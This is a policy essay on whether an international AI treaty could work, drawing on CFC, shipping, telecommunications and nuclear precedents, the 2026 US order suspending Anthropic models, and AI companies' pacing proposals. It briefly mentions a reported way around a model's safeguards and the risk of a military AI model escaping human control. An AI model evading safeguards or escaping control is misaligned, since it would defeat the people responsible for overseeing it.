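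Suppose ten countries each need 100 units of compute a year, and a treaty divides 1,000 units among them in proportion to the needs they declare. If they all declare their real needs, each gets 100. If one declares 300, the declarations add up to 1,200, and its share rises to 250 units while each of the others gets about 83. The others would have good reason to exaggerate too. A country without any data centres could declare 100 units and rent its quota to a foreign developer, much as Tonga rented out its orbital positions.

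Negotiators could avoid this by basing quotas on something inspectors can count, such as the chips installed in each country on a date before the talks began. The Montreal Protocol similarly based its first limits on 1986 output. Negotiators could also require governments to pay a deposit for each unit of quota they claim, refundable if they return the unit unused. Falle and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for satellite companies, which would post bonds refundable once they remove their satellites from orbit.

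Launch deadlines would be a poor model for compute. A company that expects to lose an unused claim may use it just to keep it. Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) describes how Tongasat bought an ageing satellite, which sceptics took for a placeholder, and moved it to one of Tonga's positions. Under a treaty meant to limit training, a company might similarly train a model nobody needed just to keep its claim to compute. The American rules on CFCs avoided this incentive because a company that left allowances unused kept the same baseline for later years.

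## The case that governments would shield their AI companies

When a government files for a hundred thousand satellites that may never be launched, it helps its company and gives up almost nothing. Sceptics of an AI treaty expect governments to do far more for AI developers, because governments would have far more to lose by restraining them than by restraining satellite companies.

A treaty that works through states needs each government to value the rule more than what its companies lose by obeying it. Governments could do this for CFCs and cargo ships because changing the gas in refrigerators and stopping merchant tankers from dumping oil did not weaken their armed forces. But many governments regard frontier AI as a source of military and economic power. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the British and American bodies that test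 models have shifted their emphasis from safety to security. It also mentions reports that AI models supported the American operation to remove Nicolás Maduro from Venezuela.

A government could protect its developers without openly breaking the treaty. Its regulator could approve every application, send few inspectors or classify the test results. The government could also refuse inspections from the start. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance because of concerns about proprietary information, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while party to the same treaty until defectors exposed it.

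Whether a government gains by shielding its AI companies depends partly on what other governments do. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $6 billion a year in expected harm to the United States if American developers obeyed it, and another $6 billion if Chinese developers did. If only American developers obey, rivals catch up and the country loses $10 billion, which leaves it $4 billion worse off after counting the harm avoided. If Chinese developers obey too, the American lead barely changes. The rule then costs the United States $3 billion and prevents $12 billion of harm, a net gain of $9 billion. But the United States could do better still by quietly exempting its own companies while China obeyed. It would avoid $6 billion of harm from Chinese models and might gain $5 billion from a longer lead, for a total of $11 billion.

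A sceptic can accept that two countries would both gain from a common rule and still expect both to cheat. Cheating is less likely if each country can detect the other's violations. If a government values its lead so highly that even mutual restraint looks like a loss, it won't sign.

### Warships, military radio and halon

Shipping and telecommunications law avoids some of this conflict by leaving out the armed forces. SOLAS does not apply to warships or troopships. MARPOL exempts warships, naval auxiliaries and other state ships while they are used only for government non-commercial service. Governments must still make these ships follow MARPOL as far as is reasonable and practicable.

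Article 48 of the ITU Constitution leaves states their "entire freedom" over military radio. Military stations should still avoid harmful interference as far as possible. If they provide a public service, such as carrying private messages, they must generally follow the ordinary rules for that service.

The Montreal Protocol has no general military exemption, although armed forces depended on halons. Halon-1301 can put out a fire inside a tank within a fraction of a second without suffocating the crew, and in the early 1990s few substitutes could do the same in such a small space. Industrialised countries nevertheless had to stop producing halons from January 1994. The parties could allow further production for essential uses, but they allowed none for 1994 because they judged existing stocks sufficient. The US Clean Air Act lets the president order production of certain halons for national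 security, but only as far as the Protocol permits.

Armed forces could accept the Montreal Protocol because it limits the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, not their use. The US Defense Department set up a reserve of halons and other ozone-depleting chemicals to supply its existing tanks, ships and aircraft. So governments sometimes accept environmental limits on military supplies, although here they did not have to give up any weapon.

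### One model with civilian and military customers

An AI developer may sell the same model to a bank and a defence ministry, whereas warships and cargo ships are separate vessels. RUSI describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over using frontier models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

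If a treaty exempted every model that armed forces use, a developer could escape the rules by signing one defence contract. MARPOL's wording suggests a narrower exemption. A state-owned tanker loses its exemption if it carries commercial cargo, because it is no longer only on government service. Under similar wording, a model sold to the public would have to meet the civilian rules, including any on its training, even if armed forces also used it. The armed forces could adapt a copy on their own computers, and the treaty would not cover what they did with it.

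Governments might still resist, because inspectors who examined the civilian version would learn a lot about the military one. A government could also pay for a separate military model from the start, as it pays for warships. The exemption would then be easy to apply, but the treaty would not address the risk of the military model escaping human control.

The halon approach would avoid having to define military use, because a limit on new training would apply to everyone and armed forces could keep using the models they already had. But unlike stored halon, which works as well as new halon, an old model falls behind those of any country that keeps training. So armed forces would probably accept such a limit only if they believed that their rivals had stopped too.

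### The Net-Zero Framework

A recent dispute over ships' greenhouse gas emissions shows what can happen when a major power opposes a treaty rule. In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee voted 63 to 16 to approve the Net-Zero Framework, a set of amendments to MARPOL (Green Award, *MEPC 83*, 2025). The framework would apply to ships over 5,000 gross tons, which produce 85 percent of international shipping's carbon dioxide emissions (IMO, 2025).

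Each ship would have to reduce its emissions per unit of energy, counting emissions from both making and burning the fuel. Every year would have a lenient target and a strict one. A ship that missed either target would buy "remedial units", at an initial price of $380 for each tonne above the lenient target and $100 for each tonne between the two. The money would go into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries. A ship that beat the strict target would earn surplus units, which it could save or transfer to other ships.

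A hypothetical ship burns 10,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, which contains about 400 million megajoules of energy. It emits 93.3 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, the 2008 average that the framework uses as its baseline for reductions.

| 2028 | Emissions per megajoule | Ship's excess, tonnes | Price per tonne | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the lenient target (4% reduction) | 89.6 to 93.3 grams | about 1,490 | $380 | about $570,000 |
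| Between the targets (17% reduction for the strict one) | 77.4 to 89.6 grams | about 4,850 | $100 | about $485,000 |

The total is about $1.05 million. If fuel costs $500 a tonne, this would add about a fifth to the ship's fuel bill, and the cost would rise as the targets tightened.

Flag states and classification societies would verify each ship's figures, and port officers would check the resulting statement of compliance. *How enforcement will work under the IMO NZF*, from the Mærsk Mc-Kinney Møller Center for Zero Carbon Shipping, points out that officers could detain a ship without this statement even if its flag state had not accepted the rules. The United States therefore could not fully protect its companies by staying out, which gave it a reason to stop the framework for everyone.

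The American delegation withdrew from the April meeting and warned of "reciprocal measures", according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. In August, Rubio, Lutnick and two other US cabinet members issued the *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. It called the framework a global carbon tax that would favour China and shut out American liquefied natural gas and biofuels, and warned other IMO members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate". A week before the October vote, the United States threatened the framework's supporters with visa restrictions and sanctions, according to MarineLink's *US Threatens States that Back IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2025). It was also considering port fees and limits on access to American ports.

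On 17 October 2025 Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning the IMO meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some governments that had backed the framework in April voted for the delay. Some delegates blamed "outside pressures" more than concerns about the text. Lloyd's List reports that China and Russia supported the delay and that EU countries opposed it, except Greece and Cyprus, which abstained.

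Supporters also had reason to fear that a vote they won would be overturned. States with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can do this by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register about 45 percent of the world fleet's carrying capacity, so they and one other large registry could probably have overturned the decision. All of them would lose customers if their ships could not call at American ports.

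The IMO's Net-Zero Framework survived another round of talks largely intact in September 2026 (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). But a later working group produced no agreed text, and several delegations argued that MARPOL's air pollution annex could not require payments. The IMO had reserved 4 December for the adjourned session but used the day to extend its ordinary committee meeting, so it held no vote on adoption (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026).

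Governments instead agreed on an outline for a weaker text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the two targets with one that would later split into two, without specifying how strict they would be. It would also let companies invest in projects to clean up shipping, and perhaps profit from them, instead of paying into the fund. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the United States still rejects any mandatory charge and proposes voluntary rewards.

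The rules would now take effect in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that negotiations in April 2027 will concern the new text. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote on the grounds that governments would still have to cooperate on guidelines and certification afterwards.

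The shipping dispute supports the sceptics' case that governments would shield their AI companies. The United States registers few of the world's merchant ships, yet it helped stop a rule that had won a vote by a wide margin six months earlier. On AI, it would be defending its own companies, and it might not need to threaten anyone, because a treaty without the United States would not cover most frontier models.

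But Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters also fought the framework, and a charge on fuel is easier to oppose than a safety standard. The US Coast Guard still inspects ships under SOLAS and MARPOL, and the United States has used access to its ports to press for stricter rules, such as double hulls on oil tankers. An AI treaty would probably need the support of the United States and China more than the support of most governments.

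### The order to suspend two Anthropic models

The US government can also act quickly against an AI company. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the government ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and another new one, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

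The order took the form of an export control, and the letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process to be transparent and set out in statute. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it.

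Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on 30 June he told the company it no longer needed a licence to export either model. Anthropic restored access the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what the company had changed to satisfy the government. The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

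Norway said it faced a similar difficulty over Starlink terminals in Iran, and the service stayed on. The order to Anthropic, however, came from its own government, so the company cut off everyone.

The government has also made a less formal request. The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. While testing unreleased models, both companies had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said they had told the government first and restricted access to the findings.

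### Whom a government protects

The June order was meant to keep a capability out of foreign hands. A treaty would often require an American regulator to hold back a profitable model because it endangered people in other countries. The order shows that the government has the power to hold back a model, but not that it would be willing to do so to protect people abroad.

The cut-off may even have made a treaty harder to negotiate. It showed allies that they could lose access overnight, and RUSI argues that this adds to other governments' desire for AI of their own. A group of British companies has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. If such projects succeed, more governments will have a developer to protect.

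The cryptography request is more encouraging, because weaknesses in widely used algorithms threaten American banks as well as foreign ones. Governments are most likely to restrain their companies for other countries' benefit when their own citizens face the same danger. That would probably be the case with a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus. But if a model helped its home government break into foreign networks, that government would have a strong reason to protect the developer.

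### When governments have restrained their own industries

Supporters of a treaty reply that governments do restrain profitable industries when their own voters demand it. The United States banned most CFC aerosols nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and three American states already regulate frontier developers. But neither the aerosol ban nor these state laws required the country to give up a military advantage.

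Chemical weapons are a better test of whether governments shield their companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Wasil and colleagues note that its inspectors can visit any member, and the sites they inspect include private chemical plants. The US government accepted foreign inspectors in the chemical industry, where American manufacturers supported the convention. In 2001 it refused them in the similar drug industry, where companies had resisted inspections under the biological weapons treaty.

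Even so, Congress let the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection on national security grounds, and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Chemical weapons had also lost much of their military value to the United States by the 1990s, while AI's is growing.

Another reply is that governments could agree on civilian AI first, as Trager and colleagues propose. An agreement on testing commercial products seems realistic. A cap on compute would be harder to agree on, because the companies under the cap would also supply the armed forces.

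### Proposals based on nuclear institutions

Other researchers would start from nuclear agreements instead of ozone, shipping or telecommunications. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares four institutions, partly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

| Institution | What it would do | Early step |
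|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Assess large training runs in advance, audit data centres and eventually approve releases | Developers notify the government before training |
| International AI Agency | Harmonise and monitor national rules, and share AI's benefits | National AI safety institutes work together on tests |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Deny advanced chips to countries without certified regulation | A registry gives each chip a unique ID |
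| Allied public-private partnership | Train frontier models in a joint project of the United States, its allies and companies | A pilot project |

The chips agreement resembles the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, with chips as the main reward for joining. Belfield sees the concentrated AI supply chain as an advantage for governance, since many steps in the chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each dual-use item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

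The allied partnership would change shielding more than the other institutions would. Governments would share control of the developer, so the United States could not favour it without its allies knowing. But the project would be a strategic asset by design, which would give China more reason to race against it. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's final phase.

When Belfield wrote in September 2024, American developers had to report their largest training runs to the federal government. That requirement was one of the first steps, but President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

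A plan from the World Internet Conference, a body based in China, puts the United Nations at the centre instead. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* criticises export controls and "technological blockades" for making countries less willing to cooperate. The incentive Belfield offers for joining could therefore look to China like more of the policy it already resents.

Nuclear institutions also depend on the most powerful states. The IAEA can report a violation, but only the UN Security Council can order all UN members to impose sanctions on the offender, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto such an order. Wasil and colleagues recount how the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although inspectors continued to find that Iran was complying. In 2022, Russia stopped inspections under its nuclear arms treaty with the United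 States. Similar vetoes in an AI agency might make the United States and China more willing to join, but the agency could do little if either country protected its own developers.

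## Whether AI companies would gain from a common rule, as CFC makers did

A government is less likely to shield its companies from a treaty if the companies want one. DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, opposed controls for more than a decade but backed international limits in 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol. In November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI also called for limits on their own industry. Whether these calls could lead to a treaty depends partly on whether AI companies have reasons similar to those that changed DuPont's position.

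### DuPont from 1974 to 1988

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. After two chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs would destroy stratospheric ozone, DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for better evidence. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but warned that they supported $8 billion a year of business and 200,000 American jobs.

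CFC makers' customers began giving up the chemicals before the US government required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax said it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Almost every American company had switched to alternatives by the time federal agencies banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). The alternatives were cheaper for most sprays.

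Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden passed bans similar to the American one, but the rest of Europe did not. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other US producers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the American ban. They now had more factories than they needed, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for over a decade.

DuPont spent about $70 million on research into CFC substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its scientists found several, but they were too toxic or too expensive to compete while CFCs remained legal. When the EPA proposed extending CFC restrictions beyond aerosols in 1980, DuPont helped organise a lobby of CFC producers and users to resist. The pressure eased after new reports from the National Academy of Sciences cut the predicted ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan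 administration did not want more regulation. DuPont stopped funding the research.

British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began modelling what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone losses in almost every case. That September the company announced support for international limits. It later backed the Protocol's 50 percent cut, although it would have preferred 20 to 30 years for a full transition. On 15 March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. Nine days later DuPont said it would phase out CFCs completely.

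### Profit, law and science

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont saw a way to turn a poor business into a better one. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had become cheap bulk chemicals, while DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and face less competition. According to Andersen and colleagues, experts convened by the EPA in 1987 estimated that the substitutes would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs.

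Suppose a company earns $10 million a year selling 100,000 tonnes of CFCs, which cost $1.40 a kilogram to make and sell for $1.50. If it switches to 30,000 tonnes of a substitute that costs $6 a kilogram to make and sells for $7.50, it earns $45 million a year. But research and new plants might cost $300 million, and the extra $35 million a year would take almost nine years to repay that. Such a company needs a law that bans the sale of CFCs and allows the substitute for a long time.

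Profit therefore does not explain the timing. DuPont had known about possible substitutes since the 1970s but had shelved them because customers had no reason to pay more. By 1986 it had good grounds to expect a law that would give customers a reason. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division, and the head of the industry lobby both thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted.

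DuPont had also seen the effects of the United States regulating alone with the aerosol ban, so its support for the Protocol depended on assurances from American officials that European producers would gain no competitive advantage.

DuPont attributed its 1988 decision to the science. One of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The dates fit this account fairly well, since the chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators on 4 March that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts and reversed his position within three weeks. But Falkner points out that the panel's report was not conclusive and did not recommend any policy, and that most companies that used CFCs kept defending the 50 percent limit. DuPont's managers also knew that the findings would soon bring tougher rules.

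The scientific evidence and DuPont's self-interest both supported a phase-out in 1988, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. In 1986 scientists still disagreed about what caused the ozone hole, so the threat of American regulation better explains the company's first move. The prospect of selling substitutes helps explain why DuPont did not simply fight regulation, as it had in the 1970s.

### How much the CFC makers gained

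Falkner focuses more on how the producers used their influence after 1987. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes to find substitutes, so they relied on companies to tell them what was feasible. Once DuPont accepted a full phase-out, others found it much harder to call one impossible.

However, the companies that bought CFCs upset the producers' plans. European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than DuPont's substitutes. Electronics companies found other ways to clean circuit boards, or stopped needing to clean them, and world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, and by 1996 such refrigerators had 90 percent of the German household market. Congress also taxed the windfall profits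 on CFCs and limited HCFCs, the substitutes that were ready first.

DuPont won some of these fights. In 1992, lobbying by American chemical and air-conditioning companies helped secure permission to use HCFCs in large buildings' air conditioners until 2030. Even so, Falkner regards the treaty as a second-best outcome for the producers, who had spent more than ten years trying to avoid regulation. DuPont's support in 1986 shows that it expected to gain more than it did.

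### Why European producers were slower

European producers had kept their aerosol customers because most of their governments rejected a ban, so they had more to lose from a limit. They also suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes. In 1987 they reluctantly accepted the idea of a cap, but only if it allowed some growth. The French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. European aerosol companies said they had no alternatives to CFCs, although the sprays they sold in the United States had been free of them since the American ban.

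The German company Hoechst moved faster than its neighbours to stop making CFCs. They brought in only 0.5 percent of its turnover of about DM 40 billion, and it was under pressure from Greenpeace and a parliamentary commission. In April 1989 it said it would end production by 1995, and it did so a year early.

In the early 1990s the two sides switched positions. DuPont and Atochem had invested heavily in HCFCs, and the American and French governments defended those chemicals. Britain's ICI had focused more on HFCs, which do not damage the ozone layer, and most other European governments wanted to phase out HCFCs sooner. Companies' views on limits seem to have depended largely on which chemicals they had to sell.

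### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a case where the makers of a chemical had little to gain from replacing it. Strawberry and tomato growers injected this gas into the soil before planting to kill fungi, worms and weeds. The parties to the Montreal Protocol added it to the treaty in 1992 and later agreed that industrialised countries would stop using it by 2005, except where growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative.

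The United States used this exception heavily. The parties allowed it about 9,500 tonnes for 2005, or 37 percent of its 1991 baseline, and American strawberry growers received exemptions until 2016. The sociologist Brian Gareau, who compared the two phase-outs in 2010, attributed much of the delay to the US government protecting its growers.

The leading chemical replacement in the United States belonged to Dow, which did not make methyl bromide, so a ban would have shifted sales from methyl bromide's makers to a competitor. Growers also had reason to resist, because fumigation was a significant expense and rival growers in Mexico could use methyl bromide until 2015 under the treaty's later deadline for developing countries. The threat of stricter American law faded in 1998, when Congress postponed its 2001 ban to match the Protocol's date.

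### When a producer backs a treaty

These cases suggest four conditions that make a producer more likely to support a treaty. The table compares these conditions with the position of frontier AI developers.

| Condition | DuPont, 1986–1988 | Methyl bromide makers | Frontier AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a substitute to sell | Yes | Mostly no | Only in part |
| The treaty binds its rivals equally | Largely | Yes for most producers, but not for their customers | No treaty yet, and Chinese rivals are close behind |
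| It expects stricter rules at home | Yes, including a possible phase-out | Less so after 1998 | Increasingly, but present laws mostly require disclosure |
| Customers can absorb the cost | Yes, in most uses | Often no | Yes for testing, less clearly for slower progress |

Methyl bromide failed on several of these at once, so it cannot show which one matters most.

### The proposals of late 2026

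In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

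On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for an American law that would include these ideas. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and related projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

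Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That seems a little harsh, but a limit that companies can keep raising is only as strict as the safeguards they must show to raise it.

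OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and better models score lower. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing between four equally likely words. Companies might agree, for example, not to train a model that scored below 3 on a shared set of texts until they could monitor its behaviour well enough.

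Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not reflect this later stage of training, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

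DuPont, a CFC maker, asked for an international rule in September 1986. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has endorsed a treaty with a specific limit. Anthropic's Dario Amodei mainly wants American legislation, along with talks with China, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman offer a starting point for shared standards among companies.

### Could a safer model be the substitute?

Amodei argues that a company that adopts a responsible safety practice can attract staff and sometimes customers, and that competitors then copy the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic.

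Customers will probably pay for some kinds of safety. A bank wants an AI agent that does not delete its records or leak its data, and a developer that can supply one can sell it, much as DuPont could sell its substitute for CFCs. A rule requiring this reliability would help the companies that already had it.

A bank that buys an AI model gains little when the model refuses to help a stranger build a biological weapon. Similarly, a refrigerator's owner bore almost none of the harm its CFCs caused by damaging the ozone layer. DuPont could sell expensive substitutes only because governments phased out cheaper CFCs. Safer AI models would need similar legal support, and regulators would have to be able to tell them from unsafe ones. A laboratory can distinguish HFC-134a from CFC-12, the refrigerant it replaced, because they are different molecules, but two AI models can perform equally well in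 tests and behave differently later.

A limit on the pace of development could also raise profits by letting companies sell each model for longer. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month until a better one replaces it. If this happens every six months, the developer makes $1 billion on each model, or $2 billion a year. If everyone slows to nine months, it makes $4 billion on each model, or about $5.3 billion a year. But if a rival outside the agreement releases a better model after six months and takes all the developer's customers for the other three, the developer makes only $1 billion every nine months, or about $1.3 billion a year.

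AI companies could gain from a common limit even without a substitute product to sell, as CFC makers had, provided that their main rivals obeyed it. But their customers would have to wait longer for better models. A government might think the wait worthwhile if the limit reduced the risk of a catastrophe, but it should not treat the companies' support for the limit as evidence that the limit would do so.

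Leading AI companies also have more to lose than DuPont did if they misjudge a rule. CFCs accounted for 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on frontier models for most of their business. Google, which makes most of its money from advertising, is closer to DuPont's position.

### Rivals at home and in China

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

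Investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic had recently gone public, and its share price rose by about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. However, one morning's trading is weak evidence, and a delay that a company chooses and can end costs it much less than a binding limit would.

American developers could solve part of the problem by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need the government's support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. A regulator should be suspicious, because by the calculation above, an agreement to release models less often could more than double a company's profit whether or not anyone used the time to improve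 safety.

The CFC makers largely avoided this difficulty. Governments set the limits. Producers started industry-wide programmes in 1987 and 1988, but these only tested whether substitutes were toxic or harmed the environment. Thirteen companies took part at first, and 17 by the mid-1990s. A few also developed substitutes in pairs, as Atochem and Allied-Signal did, but the large producers competed fiercely to sell them. AI companies could share safety tests and leave governments to decide how fast they may develop AI.

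Getting China to accept a common rule would probably be harder. DuPont wanted the treaty to bind European producers on the same terms. Amodei hopes to coordinate with China on safety, but he also wants to keep American export controls on chips, which would hold Chinese developers back whether or not they accepted common rules. He considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Export controls may reassure American companies enough to accept limits at home, but they give China less reason to accept them.

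### The threat of stricter law, and the lobbying record

DuPont faced a possible US ban on CFCs. US state laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents, and their fines are small for a large developer, so a company has little reason to seek a treaty to escape them. However, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports growing calls for new restrictions, with the balance of power in Washington about to shift.

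The companies' requests before November 2026 help show how far they would accept a binding rule. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt AI companies from state laws if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. That August it urged California's governor to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The same month, Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. The fund later campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

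Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and Amodei publicly opposed that year's attempt in Congress to block state AI laws. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. But the rules it had asked for were modest. That June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic and other safety advocates had focused on measures such as transparency laws and chip controls, and that these were not enough.

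The November proposals therefore go further than either company's earlier lobbying, and the change is larger for OpenAI. A company can oppose a patchwork of state laws and still sincerely want a single strict rule, and DuPont also preferred one international limit to tougher American ones. A good test is whether a company would accept a national law that left states free to do more. Amodei says he would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that federal law should be mainly a floor, and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued for the harm they cause. A company gives up more by taking this position than by asking for federal rules to replace state ones.

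### What customers would pay

DuPont's customers could afford the substitutes because CFCs were a tiny part of the cost of their products. If a $500 refrigerator contained half a kilogram of CFCs at $1.50 a kilogram, a tenfold price rise would add less than $7 to its cost. Manufacturers worried more about having to scrap equipment early, and a gradual phase-out addressed much of that concern.

Safety testing would probably be just as affordable. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue spent $200 million a year on tests and outside evaluators, it could recover the cost by raising prices 1 percent. But a limit on capabilities would deny customers a better model at any price. A hospital that expected the next model to improve its diagnoses would lose more than a refrigerator maker did when it gave up CFCs, and so might a company whose foreign competitors could use a better model. Some American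 businesses have already shown that they will turn to foreign developers by adopting cheap Chinese models.

### Would the rules keep smaller companies out?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to protect their lead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

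The ozone treaty partly supports this worry. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the large chemical companies gained as a group, while small producers, especially in developing countries, lost because they could not make the substitutes. Governments also refused to make the large companies license their technology.

Which AI companies would gain from a common rule would depend on the kind of rule. A cap on capabilities would bind the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up. Compulsory evaluators would favor the leaders if they cost every company the same, since $50 million a year is 0.25 percent of $20 billion in annual revenue but 25 percent of $200 million. California and New York limit this problem by applying their heavier duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

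A revenue threshold would not help open-weight developers if the rule required companies to keep dangerous models secure, because nobody can secure a model after publishing its weights. Such a rule might still be justified for the most dangerous models, but it would remove some of the leading companies' cheapest competitors.

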